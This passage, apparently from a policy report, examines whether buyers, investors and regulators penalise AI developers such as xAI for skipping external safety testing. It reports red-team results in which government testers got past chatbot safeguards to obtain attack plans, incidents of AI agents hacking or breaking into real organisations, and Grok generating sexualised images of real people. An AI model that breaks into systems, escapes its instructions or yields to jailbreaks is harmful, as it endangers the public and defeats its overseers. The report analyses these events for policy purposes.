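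There is no public case of a named buyer rejecting an AI developer over safety testing. This is only weak evidence that such rejections are rare, since buyers rarely explain in public why a bidder lost. A bank that dropped a developer because its model card lacked detail would probably end contact without giving a reason. But testing advocates and the rival that won the contract would have good reason to publicize such a case. If these rejections were common, at least one should have become public by now.

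### Buying Grok from Microsoft

Many companies buy access to AI models through a cloud provider and never deal with the developer. Microsoft, for example, added Grok 3 to its Azure cloud service in May 2025. It hosts the model and bills customers for it under the usual Azure service agreements. A company that already uses Azure has Microsoft's security certificates on file and a contract its lawyers have approved, so it can start using Grok without asking xAI any questions.

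Microsoft's assurances are useful because they cover where the data goes and how reliably the service runs. Azure customers can also put Microsoft's content filters around the model. As TAIRC notes, a reseller that adds moderation changes both the performance and the risk, so a company using Grok through Azure may get a better-behaved product than people who use it on X. But the assurances don't cover whether an outsider tested the model before xAI released it, and a buyer whose contract is with Microsoft has less reason to ask about that.

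The Cloud Security Alliance's separate guidelines for cloud providers and their customers show how a buyer can overlook the developer's testing. In *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, the yearly independent assessment covers the cloud company. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, however, calls for customers to include the developers behind their services in their own risk assessments. A customer that follows this advice will still ask xAI about its tests, even though it bought through Microsoft largely for convenience.

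A reseller can also act as the outside tester. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, The Verge reported that Microsoft was keeping Grok 4 in a restricted preview while it tested the model. Grok 4 went on general sale in Azure at the end of September, nearly 12 weeks after xAI had released it. The delay may not have been a penalty, since Grok 3 had taken about 13 weeks to reach Azure, before any such scandal.

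Still, resellers may be the buyers best placed to demand external pre-deployment testing, because there are only a few large cloud companies and they employ people who understand the results. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google all refused to list a frontier model without an outside test, its developer would lose access to thousands of customers at once. However, Google builds its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in developers, so a common rule might raise competition concerns.

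### Ratings and market shares

Buyers who don't want to investigate developers themselves can consult public ratings. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, models and products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gives an expert panel's grades for eight companies. The table shows the December 2025 editions of both alongside Menlo's estimates of each developer's share of American business spending on access to language models in 2025.

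| Developer | Transparency score | Safety grade | Share of business spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ | 27% |
| Google | 41 | C | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D | About 1% for all Chinese open-weight models |
| Meta | 31 | D | Part of the remaining 12% |
| xAI | 14 | D | Part of the remaining 12% |

The three developers with the longest records of outside testing have the best safety grades and nearly 90% of the spending. This doesn't show that businesses reward testing, and there are several better explanations for the pattern.

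The successful developers differ from the others in almost everything else. Anthropic's models were especially good at programming, which was the largest business use. OpenAI had a long head start, and Google could sell Gemini to its existing cloud customers. xAI began selling access to its models only in late 2024. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and Meta gives its models away, so businesses that run Meta's models on their own computers may not appear in figures for spending on access.

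Causation could also run the other way, with sales producing at least some of the transparency. A developer with many corporate customers answers a lot of questionnaires, so it hires people to write documents and arrange audits. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index and still has only a small part of this market, which suggests that transparency alone doesn't bring large sales.

The ratings don't measure outside testing very well either. The Future of Life Institute's July *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Anthropic first with a C+, partly because it was the only company to run biological risk trials with human participants, but Anthropic ran those trials itself. The institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), which scores only how developers identify risks, put Meta first with 33%, ahead of Anthropic with 28% and OpenAI with 27%, while xAI got 5%. OpenAI scored 3% for bringing in outsiders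 to look for unknown risks, and the other four developers scored zero. If those scores are right, even the developers known for outside testing do little of this open-ended kind.

xAI's low scores also don't prove that it had no outside tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI replied to a survey that it had commissioned external tests, and that they were complete before it deployed the model widely inside the company. It didn't name the testers. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, then has its own experts rate how severe the findings are and write the reports. A buyer that sees "externally tested" on both companies' forms would learn very little about the difference.

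A fair test of whether corporate buyers care about external testing would compare sales of the same model with and without an outside report. The closest real case is xAI's agreement with CAISI in May 2026. If business customers reward testing, Grok's sales to them should have risen afterward relative to its rivals'. But xAI kept releasing new models and signed new government deals in the same period, and it doesn't publish figures that would separate the agreement's effect from theirs.

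### Four chatbots fail the same test

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators gave two randomly chosen chatbots a bombing scenario and the other two a scenario about attacking the electrical grid. All four at first refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards in under 12 hours and obtained usable help.

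FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that outside experts reviewed the results and agreed that the attacks would have had an effect. GAO called the plans largely viable. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date when no event was scheduled. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience.

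The companies' objections have some merit. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and found more refusals and safer answers, but no independent party has confirmed this. One company told GAO that about a third of its answers to more than 300 prompts were harmless, a third were refusals, and many of the rest steered the user elsewhere. GAO's Kevin Walsh was unimpressed because the investigators still got what they wanted.

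GAO didn't reveal which results came from which chatbot, and it agreed that the test couldn't rank the chatbots. So a buyer can't use the test to show whether Grok is worse than its better-tested rivals or just as good. The test does show that a persistent user may still get dangerous help from a chatbot with a record of outside testing.

Invented probabilities can illustrate how much GAO's result should change a buyer's mind. Suppose that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had all undergone thorough outside testing, and that any chatbot without it would certainly fail within 12 hours. If testing lowered that chance to 80%, all three would still fail about half the time, but if it lowered the chance to 30%, all three would fail less than 3% of the time. GAO's result is therefore decent evidence that testing doesn't protect strongly, but it is compatible with testing helping a little. One trial of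 each chatbot is too few to show much more.

A pass-or-fail result is also a crude measure of safety. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to break the safeguards against one kind of biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart, and few casual criminals would keep trying for that long. Buyers would therefore learn more by asking the developer who attacked the model, for how long, with what access, and what was fixed afterward, and by asking again when the model changes.

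## Investors, users and public scandal

Investors could penalize a developer for avoiding external safety testing by paying less for its shares or charging it more interest. They don't seem to have done this to xAI, whose valuation rose almost tenfold between May 2024 and January 2026. A scandal over sexualized images made with Grok hurt the company in early 2026, when three countries blocked the chatbot and several regulators opened cases. But these governments were punishing visible harm, and the outside tests that frontier models usually get wouldn't have covered it.

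### What investors paid for xAI

Even a small discount on its share price would be expensive for a developer, because frontier models need so much capital. On January 6, 2026, xAI announced that it had raised $20bn. If investors had paid 1% less for each share, xAI would have had to issue about $200m more stock to raise the same amount. External testing cost $43m in the hypothetical example above, so a discount of about 0.2% would have been enough to justify testing.

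xAI's valuations show no sign of such a discount, though one that small would be hard to detect. Investors valued the company at $24bn in May 2024 and at roughly twice that by December. Musk put it at $80bn when he merged it with X in March 2025, and press reports put it at about $230bn in January 2026. Between March 2025 and January 2026, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and Grok praised Hitler on X. The January announcement came while newspapers were covering the image scandal, but investors had presumably agreed to the terms earlier.

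Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) puts the combined company's value at $1.25tn, of which xAI reportedly accounted for $250bn. That price is poor evidence of what investors thought of xAI, because Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its listing prospectus, describes the merger as a transaction between "entities under common control".

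SpaceX submitted its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on March 30. It listed in June, offering about 556 million shares at $135 each, or $75bn in total. By October 20 the shares had reached $147.79 and the company was worth about $2tn, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

Outside investors set that price, but they were also buying into SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses. The investor Tunguz calculates that the AI unit, which includes X, brought in 17% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the unit's share at 6.7% without X's advertising. The blog The Innovation Attorney estimates that 47% of the prospectus's narrative was about AI, so investors were probably paying mostly for the unit's potential.

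In mid-2025 xAI borrowed $5bn, paying a high interest rate of about 12.5% on much of it. But xAI was losing money quickly, which alone could justify that rate, and the lenders set the terms before Grok 4 came out. Since the merger, xAI has had a much richer parent, SpaceX. The broker XTB reports that SpaceX issued its first bonds, worth $25bn, and had $100bn in cash and investments at the end of June.

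Shareholders who want more testing also have little power to get it. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote him.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the document should be a good source on a developer's testing. SpaceX writes in its prospectus that it devotes significant resources to testing its AI but "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise. It acknowledges allegations that Grok is susceptible to data poisoning, and government reviewers quoted by Senator Warren made the same complaint. The passage doesn't mention outside testers, so an investor can't tell from it who does the testing.

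SpaceX was franker about the images, describing Grok's "Spicy" mode, which has fewer filters, as a risk. PC Gamer quotes SpaceX's warning that such features could lead to lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it can sell its products. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes another warning that inquiries into sexualized images could cause "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

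These warnings show that SpaceX's lawyers took the matter seriously, but investors can't read much into any single one, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The money a company sets aside for legal losses is more informative, because accounting rules require the company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate the amount. SpaceX had set aside $530m as of December 2025, in part for complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

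At least one investor group complained about omissions from the prospectus. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group about staff departures from xAI and Musk's remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group also mentioned testing, but it meant an accounting test of whether xAI's assets had lost value, not a safety test.

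### The image scandal

People had been using Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. A user on X could reply to a woman's photo with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. The practice became widespread in late December. By one estimate, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour on January 5 and 6, 2026. In a separate analysis of 20,000 images from the last week of December, about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

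xAI changed the product in stages. On January 9 it stopped Grok's account on X from making images for people who didn't pay, though they could still make them through X's editing tool and Grok's own site and app. On January 14 it announced that X users could no longer put real people into revealing clothing. Journalists found later that month that the tools still allowed it, and in June *Wired* found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women.

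Charging for the feature was an odd safeguard. It made abusers easier to identify, but it also gave people drawn by the scandal a reason to subscribe.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 to February 1 | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| January 11 to 23 | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened an investigation |
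| January 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation |
| January 16 to 21 | Philippines | Blocked Grok |
| January 26 | European Commission | Announced an investigation |
| February 3 | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices in a wider criminal inquiry |
| February | Ireland's data protection regulator | Opened an investigation |
| June 11 | Canada's privacy commissioner | Found that Grok had violated privacy law |

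Private lawsuits followed. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over fake images of her, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March. The city of Baltimore and a British member of Parliament have also sued.

The three blocks on Grok worked somewhat like South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads. Governments objected to something specific, the company promised to fix it, and the governments restored access. But Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks in the same month that journalists were still getting Grok to undress people in images. Companies have less reason to look for faults in advance if they expect governments to accept a promise to fix them.

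### What the scandal cost

The blocks themselves cost xAI very little. Excluding X's advertising revenue, the AI unit earned about $1.25bn in 2025. If the three countries together provided 5% of that, which is probably generous, and all three had blocked Grok for 22 days, as Indonesia did, the loss would have been less than $4m.

The legal costs could be much larger. British law lets Ofcom fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The maximum would be about $320m if Ofcom counted only the AI unit's 2025 revenue, and nearly $1.9bn if it counted all of SpaceX's. The Star reported that it wasn't clear whether regulators could bar all of SpaceX from a market or only xAI.

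In August 2026 SpaceX reported $354m for probable litigation losses (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). This is lower than the December figure, perhaps because SpaceX had paid some claims or revised its estimates. It also covers much more than Grok's images. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists disputes over privacy, content moderation and patents, some of which concern only X.

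The scandal did not clearly drive users away. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026, the worst month of the scandal. SpaceX later disclosed that Grok had gone through periods of falling downloads and activity, and attributed such periods to rivals' new models, its own update schedule and changes in users' habits. Those explanations are plausible, though SpaceX has reasons to prefer them to the scandal. The Innovation Attorney reports that the AI unit had 550 million monthly users and 6.3 million paying subscribers, but notes that SpaceX gave no separate figure for Grok subscriptions.

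Revenue didn't visibly suffer either. The table gives the AI unit's revenue and operating profit or loss. The annual figures come from *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The first-quarter 2026 figures come from Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Those for later quarters come from onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026), The Business Times and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is SpaceX's total minus XTB's figures for the other two units.

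| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.62bn | −$1.56bn |
| 2025 | $3.2bn | −$6.4bn |
| July to September 2025 | $813m | −$1.7bn |
| January to March 2026 | $818m | −$2.5bn |
| April to June 2026 | About $2.6bn | −$1.3bn |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56bn | +$431m |

The unit's revenue in the quarter of the scandal was almost exactly the same as six months before. Its loss grew, but the scandal is unlikely to be the main cause, because the unit was also spending $7.7bn on data centers and other investments that quarter.

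KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* attributes most of the AI revenue to renting out data centers to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, so the jump after March isn't a recovery by Grok. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.25bn a month, which at the full rate would have provided about half of the unit's revenue from July to September. One of the developers best known for outside testing is therefore now a main source of income for the company that owns xAI. If Grok lost all its users, SpaceX could rent out the computers Grok had been using, which makes any penalty from users easier to bear.

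### Would an outside test have caught it?

The usual outside tests don't cover sexualized images of real people. CAISI's agreements concern national security, and specialists such as SecureBio test for biological risks. xAI could have passed all of these tests in December 2025 and still had the same scandal in January.

A targeted test would have found the fault within minutes. The tester would have needed only a photo of a consenting colleague and the requests that people were already posting on X. Testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children is harder, because making one can be a crime even for a tester. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized bodies test AI models for this ability.

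But an outside report would probably have told xAI mostly what it already knew. Journalists had reported in May 2025, seven months before the craze, that Grok was undressing people in images, and xAI deliberately sold a mode with weaker filters. PC Gamer reports that as late as March 2026, Musk said Grok's image generator allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film. Publishing the report before the release might have helped more, because app stores and regulators could then have acted before the craze instead of during it.

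A general testing requirement might have done little to prevent the scandal. To use invented probabilities, if there was a 30% chance that outside testers would have covered image abuse, a 90% chance that they would then have found the fault, and a 30% chance that xAI would then have fixed it, testing would have had about an 8% chance of preventing the scandal. Even if SpaceX's whole $530m reserve were for Grok's images, which greatly overstates the loss, 8% of it is only about $43m, so testing would roughly have broken even at the cost used in the earlier example. A narrow test of the image tool would have cost far less and been well worth it, but xAI could have run that with its own staff.

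### When tested models broke into real systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have long records of outside testing, and both had serious incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations. External pre-deployment testing probably wouldn't have prevented any of these incidents.

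California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over Grok's images in January and sued OpenAI over the hack in November. xAI had little record of outside testing and OpenAI had a long one, but in both cases he acted after publicly visible harm. This fits the idea that harm, rather than a lack of testing by itself, triggers legal penalties.

Investors still backed Anthropic's record stock market listing 16 weeks after it disclosed the break-ins. They had time to read about the incidents, so they either expected the cost to be small or had already allowed for it in the price. Some may have taken the break-ins as a sign of how capable the models were. Anthropic's reputation for caution may also have reassured them, in which case its outside testing was worth something, but the listing doesn't show which of these explanations is right. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly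 traded when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted.

### What before-and-after comparisons can show

A comparison of share prices before and after an incident can detect only a very large penalty. SpaceX's shares fell more than 8% after its first quarterly results in August, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) connects to heavy capital spending. For a company worth $2tn, a fall of 8% is about $160bn. The $530m legal reserve is about 0.03% of the company's value, so a penalty of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary price movements. xAI had no public share price during the scandal. Its only valuations came from a funding round just before the worst of it and a merger in which Musk controlled both companies.

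Comparing revenue has a different problem, because the AI unit's revenue combined Grok with X's advertising and later with a huge rental business. People outside the company could not have told if Grok's subscriptions had halved in February. Country-level data on Grok's use would be better. If use in Indonesia stayed lower after February 1 than in neighboring countries that never blocked Grok, the block probably had a lasting effect. That effect would still be a penalty for the images, not for avoiding external testing.

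Measuring a penalty for skipping external testing is harder still, because it requires comparing two developers that had similar products and similar scandals but only one of which had used outside testers. OpenAI and xAI don't fit because their scandals, hacking a company and undressing women in photographs, are too different.

A penalty large enough to change a developer's decision may be too small for this method to detect. If an outside safety report had persuaded investors to pay 8 cents more for each $135 SpaceX share, the company would have raised about $44m more, enough to pay for the testing in the example.

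## Voluntary testing without strong penalties

Most penalties for avoiding outside tests look small, yet developers have agreed to more testing. On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, which left Meta as the most prominent American developer without one. Either something other than bans, lost sales and fines persuaded these companies, or signing burdens them very little.

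### What the five companies agreed to

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do related research with the developers. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can apparently release a model despite a bad result.

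NIST mentions no minimum number of tests and no penalty for withholding a model from testing. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for publishing results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company that signs is named in a government announcement right away, but it bears the delay, staff time and risk to its secrets only when it hands over a model, and it seems to have a lot of say over how often that happens.

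### Why they might have signed

Fear of new rules best fits the timing of the agreements. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown it could find weaknesses in critical infrastructure that had gone unnoticed for decades. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* links the new agreements to such advances in hacking ability and to competition with China. Within weeks, President Trump signed an order on frontier models, and two members of Congress from opposite parties had drafted a bill that covered security testing. A company that expected this might have volunteered for testing so that Congress would see less need for a law.

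OpenAI might also have wanted to influence the law. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published that June, lists developers' voluntary commitments and their work with CAISI among the building blocks for national rules. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) explains that OpenAI also wants Congress to adopt recent and pending state laws. So OpenAI, at least, doesn't seem to be offering voluntary tests as a permanent substitute for law.

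Hope of winning contracts is a weaker explanation, especially for xAI, which had its Pentagon award and its agreement on classified systems before it signed with CAISI. Fear of losing contracts is more plausible. The Pentagon had expelled Anthropic two months earlier over its terms of use. Every supplier could see how much a quarrel with the administration might cost, and a testing agreement was an easy way to look cooperative. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that large technology companies were pitching ideas in August to keep their federal contracts.

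xAI also had a reputation to repair after the scandal over Grok's sexualized images. But Google and Microsoft had no comparable scandal and signed on the same day, so the three companies probably had a reason in common. It may be as simple as CAISI approaching all of them at once.

The tests are also useful to developers and apparently free. Google can hire excellent chemists, but it can't give them classified intelligence about what foreign weapons programs are missing. OpenAI makes this argument in its blueprint. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the company asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it sees some benefit in the tests. But the tests would have been just as useful a year earlier, so their usefulness doesn't explain why three companies signed in May 2026.

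The likeliest account combines the low cost of signing with worry about new rules. Neither requires anyone to have punished a developer for abstaining.

### Has CAISI tested Grok?

None of xAI's main releases since May 2026 came with a public report of a CAISI test. When the company launched Grok 4.5 in July, Musk cited an internal assessment, the opinions of engineers at Tesla and SpaceX, and feedback from beta users, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*. xAI did not name Grok 4.6's cyber evaluators, and the announcement of Grok 4.7 did not mention an outside safety tester.

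CAISI may still have tested all three, since it no longer publishes its work and may have asked xAI not to disclose the tests. But xAI thanked many evaluation partners by name in the Grok 4.6 card, so it would probably have mentioned the US government too if it could.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary review that works roughly like this:

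1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
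4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They are organizations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids or hospitals.

The review period is weaker than "30 days before release" suggests, because 30 days is a maximum and a two-day review would fit. It also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at virology wouldn't qualify.

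The order also rules out using this section to create any mandatory license, preclearance or permit, so a developer that stays out faces no stated penalty. It may miss out on closer cooperation with the security agencies, but the Congressional Research Service notes that participants may face more probing questions about their training data, model design and red-teaming results. Some developers will have good reason to stay out to avoid those questions.

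### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the detailed framework on schedule by August 1, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. On August 4 the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The White House also told them it wouldn't publish the framework.

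The secrecy of the White House's AI framework makes joining harder for developers who weren't briefed on it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that these companies might not opt in because they know too little about what they would be joining. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

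Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That can't be true of the formal rules, because the order forbids a licensing requirement. But agencies might quietly favor companies that take part, and outsiders couldn't tell. Such a hidden penalty would influence only developers that know or suspect it exists, and most of those already accept outside tests.

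The administration has also used much stronger measures than the framework. Before the framework was ready, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a ban that NDTV reports lasted a couple of weeks. Security reviews reportedly delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both companies had testing agreements. xAI released Grok 4.5 in the same week as GPT-5.6, with no reported delay.

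The models' capabilities explain the difference in treatment better than the idea that the government punishes companies that cooperate. Musk himself rated Grok 4.5 as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was a step below Anthropic's strongest models. A developer could still conclude that, if the government suspends models because they are dangerous, showing it a dangerous model early might make a suspension more likely. But early access might instead let officials settle their concerns privately and avoid a suspension. The public record of two cases isn't enough to tell whether early access makes a suspension more or less likely.

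### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Meta signed although it apparently has no CAISI agreement, and Microsoft, which has one, did not sign.

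According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The outside auditor or evaluator should assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

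Like the Illinois audit, this differs from external pre-deployment testing. An auditor could check that an alarm goes off when an AI agent leaves its test environment without testing what the model knows about nerve agents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or method, so each company can presumably pick its own.

A company that breaks its promise under the accord, which Trump called morally binding, would be embarrassed but not automatically fined. AP reports that his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance, and that developers can limit independent evaluators' access or disregard their findings. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so a signatory would be taking a risk if it claimed an audit it never had, but probably not if it hired a lenient auditor and gave the auditor little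 to look at.

| Arrangement | A company that stays out | A company that joins but doesn't follow through |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, and few people would find out |
| Executive Order 14409 | No stated penalty; may miss security cooperation | No penalty in the order; the framework is secret |
| White House accord | Its name is missing from the list | Embarrassment, and possibly a lawsuit if it lied |

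The accord has had some effect. In November, OpenAI named four outside groups that will get what it calls "deep access" to its models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished models, source code and training data among the things they may see. Apollo will examine whether models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said the arrangement supports its commitments under the accord.

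That is much more than the accord requires, so the accord can't fully explain it. OpenAI announced the arrangement around the time California sued it over the Hugging Face attack, when it needed to show that outsiders were watching. xAI signed the same accord and doesn't seem to have announced anything similar. If companies that haven't had a major public failure also give auditors this much access, the accord will deserve more of the credit.

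Meanwhile, federal agencies have kept recommending outside auditors. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* mentions independent external auditors among the suggested preparations.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried something similar after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to the program's principles and work toward codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. But no outsider verified members' compliance in the program's early years, and the association didn't expel companies for falling short.

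*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether the program worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to roughly 1,500 companies, most of which were not members. American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could weight each plant's emissions by toxicity and compare plants of similar size in the same line of business. They examined which companies joined and how fast members improved compared with other companies.

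The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same type of business. Members didn't improve faster than non-members after the program began, and King and Lenox found evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements.

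Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger dealt with this problem more thoroughly in a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. This is a large increase, given that pollution in their whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

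In a companion study of accidents, however, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. One possible reason the program succeeded on accidents but failed on pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly affects the neighbors. If AI developers behave the same way, voluntary testing will do the most to prevent faults that hurt the developer, such as agents that delete its code or leak its secrets, and the least to prevent models from helping people make biological weapons, whose victims would nearly all be outside the company.

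Programs with sanctions have a better record. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programs in 2003 and found that those able to expel members for breaking the rules largely avoided attracting the worst performers. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. The factories were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but also when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor records were less likely to keep it.

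That last study is probably the most useful for AI. It suggests that frequent inspections matter more than severe penalties, and that voluntary programs work worst on the companies people most want to change.

The handful of American frontier developers can notice a free rider more easily than hundreds of chemical companies can. But researchers could detect free riding by chemical companies because the law required the companies to publish their emissions. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI models, so a study like King and Lenox's would be impossible.

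### Decay or hardening?

The chemical studies support the view that weak penalties let a good practice decline. If four developers each held back every new model for a month of outside tests, and a fifth submitted only one model a year, all five could say they have an agreement with CAISI. The fifth would release sooner and take customers from the others, who would then shorten their own tests to keep up. Testing could become nearly worthless without any developer abandoning it. OpenAI's cuts to its testing time are consistent with this, though it may have had other reasons.

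The other view is that a practice often spreads before it becomes law. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described this pattern for international norms in 1998. A few committed people persuade some governments to adopt a norm. Once enough have adopted it, often about a third, others follow to look respectable. Eventually most governments take the norm for granted, and by then it may have become law. On this view, demanding heavy penalties in 2024 might have stopped companies from signing anything.

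Published safety frameworks partly followed this path. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August, with no official penalty for the delay. A month later, California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. xAI's case fits both views because the company was slow to do what it had promised, but publishing a framework still became a legal requirement.

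External testing hasn't got that far. The number of companies with CAISI agreements rose from two to five, and the six signatories of the accord went further by accepting that "it may make sense to codify" their promises. But so far, the practices becoming law are audits, as in Illinois, and a duty to disclose whether outsiders did any testing. Companies can accept these more easily than a test of every model before release. A weak version of a voluntary norm can become entrenched in law in this way.

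Which view is right will depend on how many models each developer submits, how long the testers have with them, and what changes before release, most of which is not public. If CAISI published those three facts without its findings, outsiders could see within a year or two whether testing was getting weaker. Developers might object that even the timing reveals something about their plans, but a six-month delay in publication would mostly address that.

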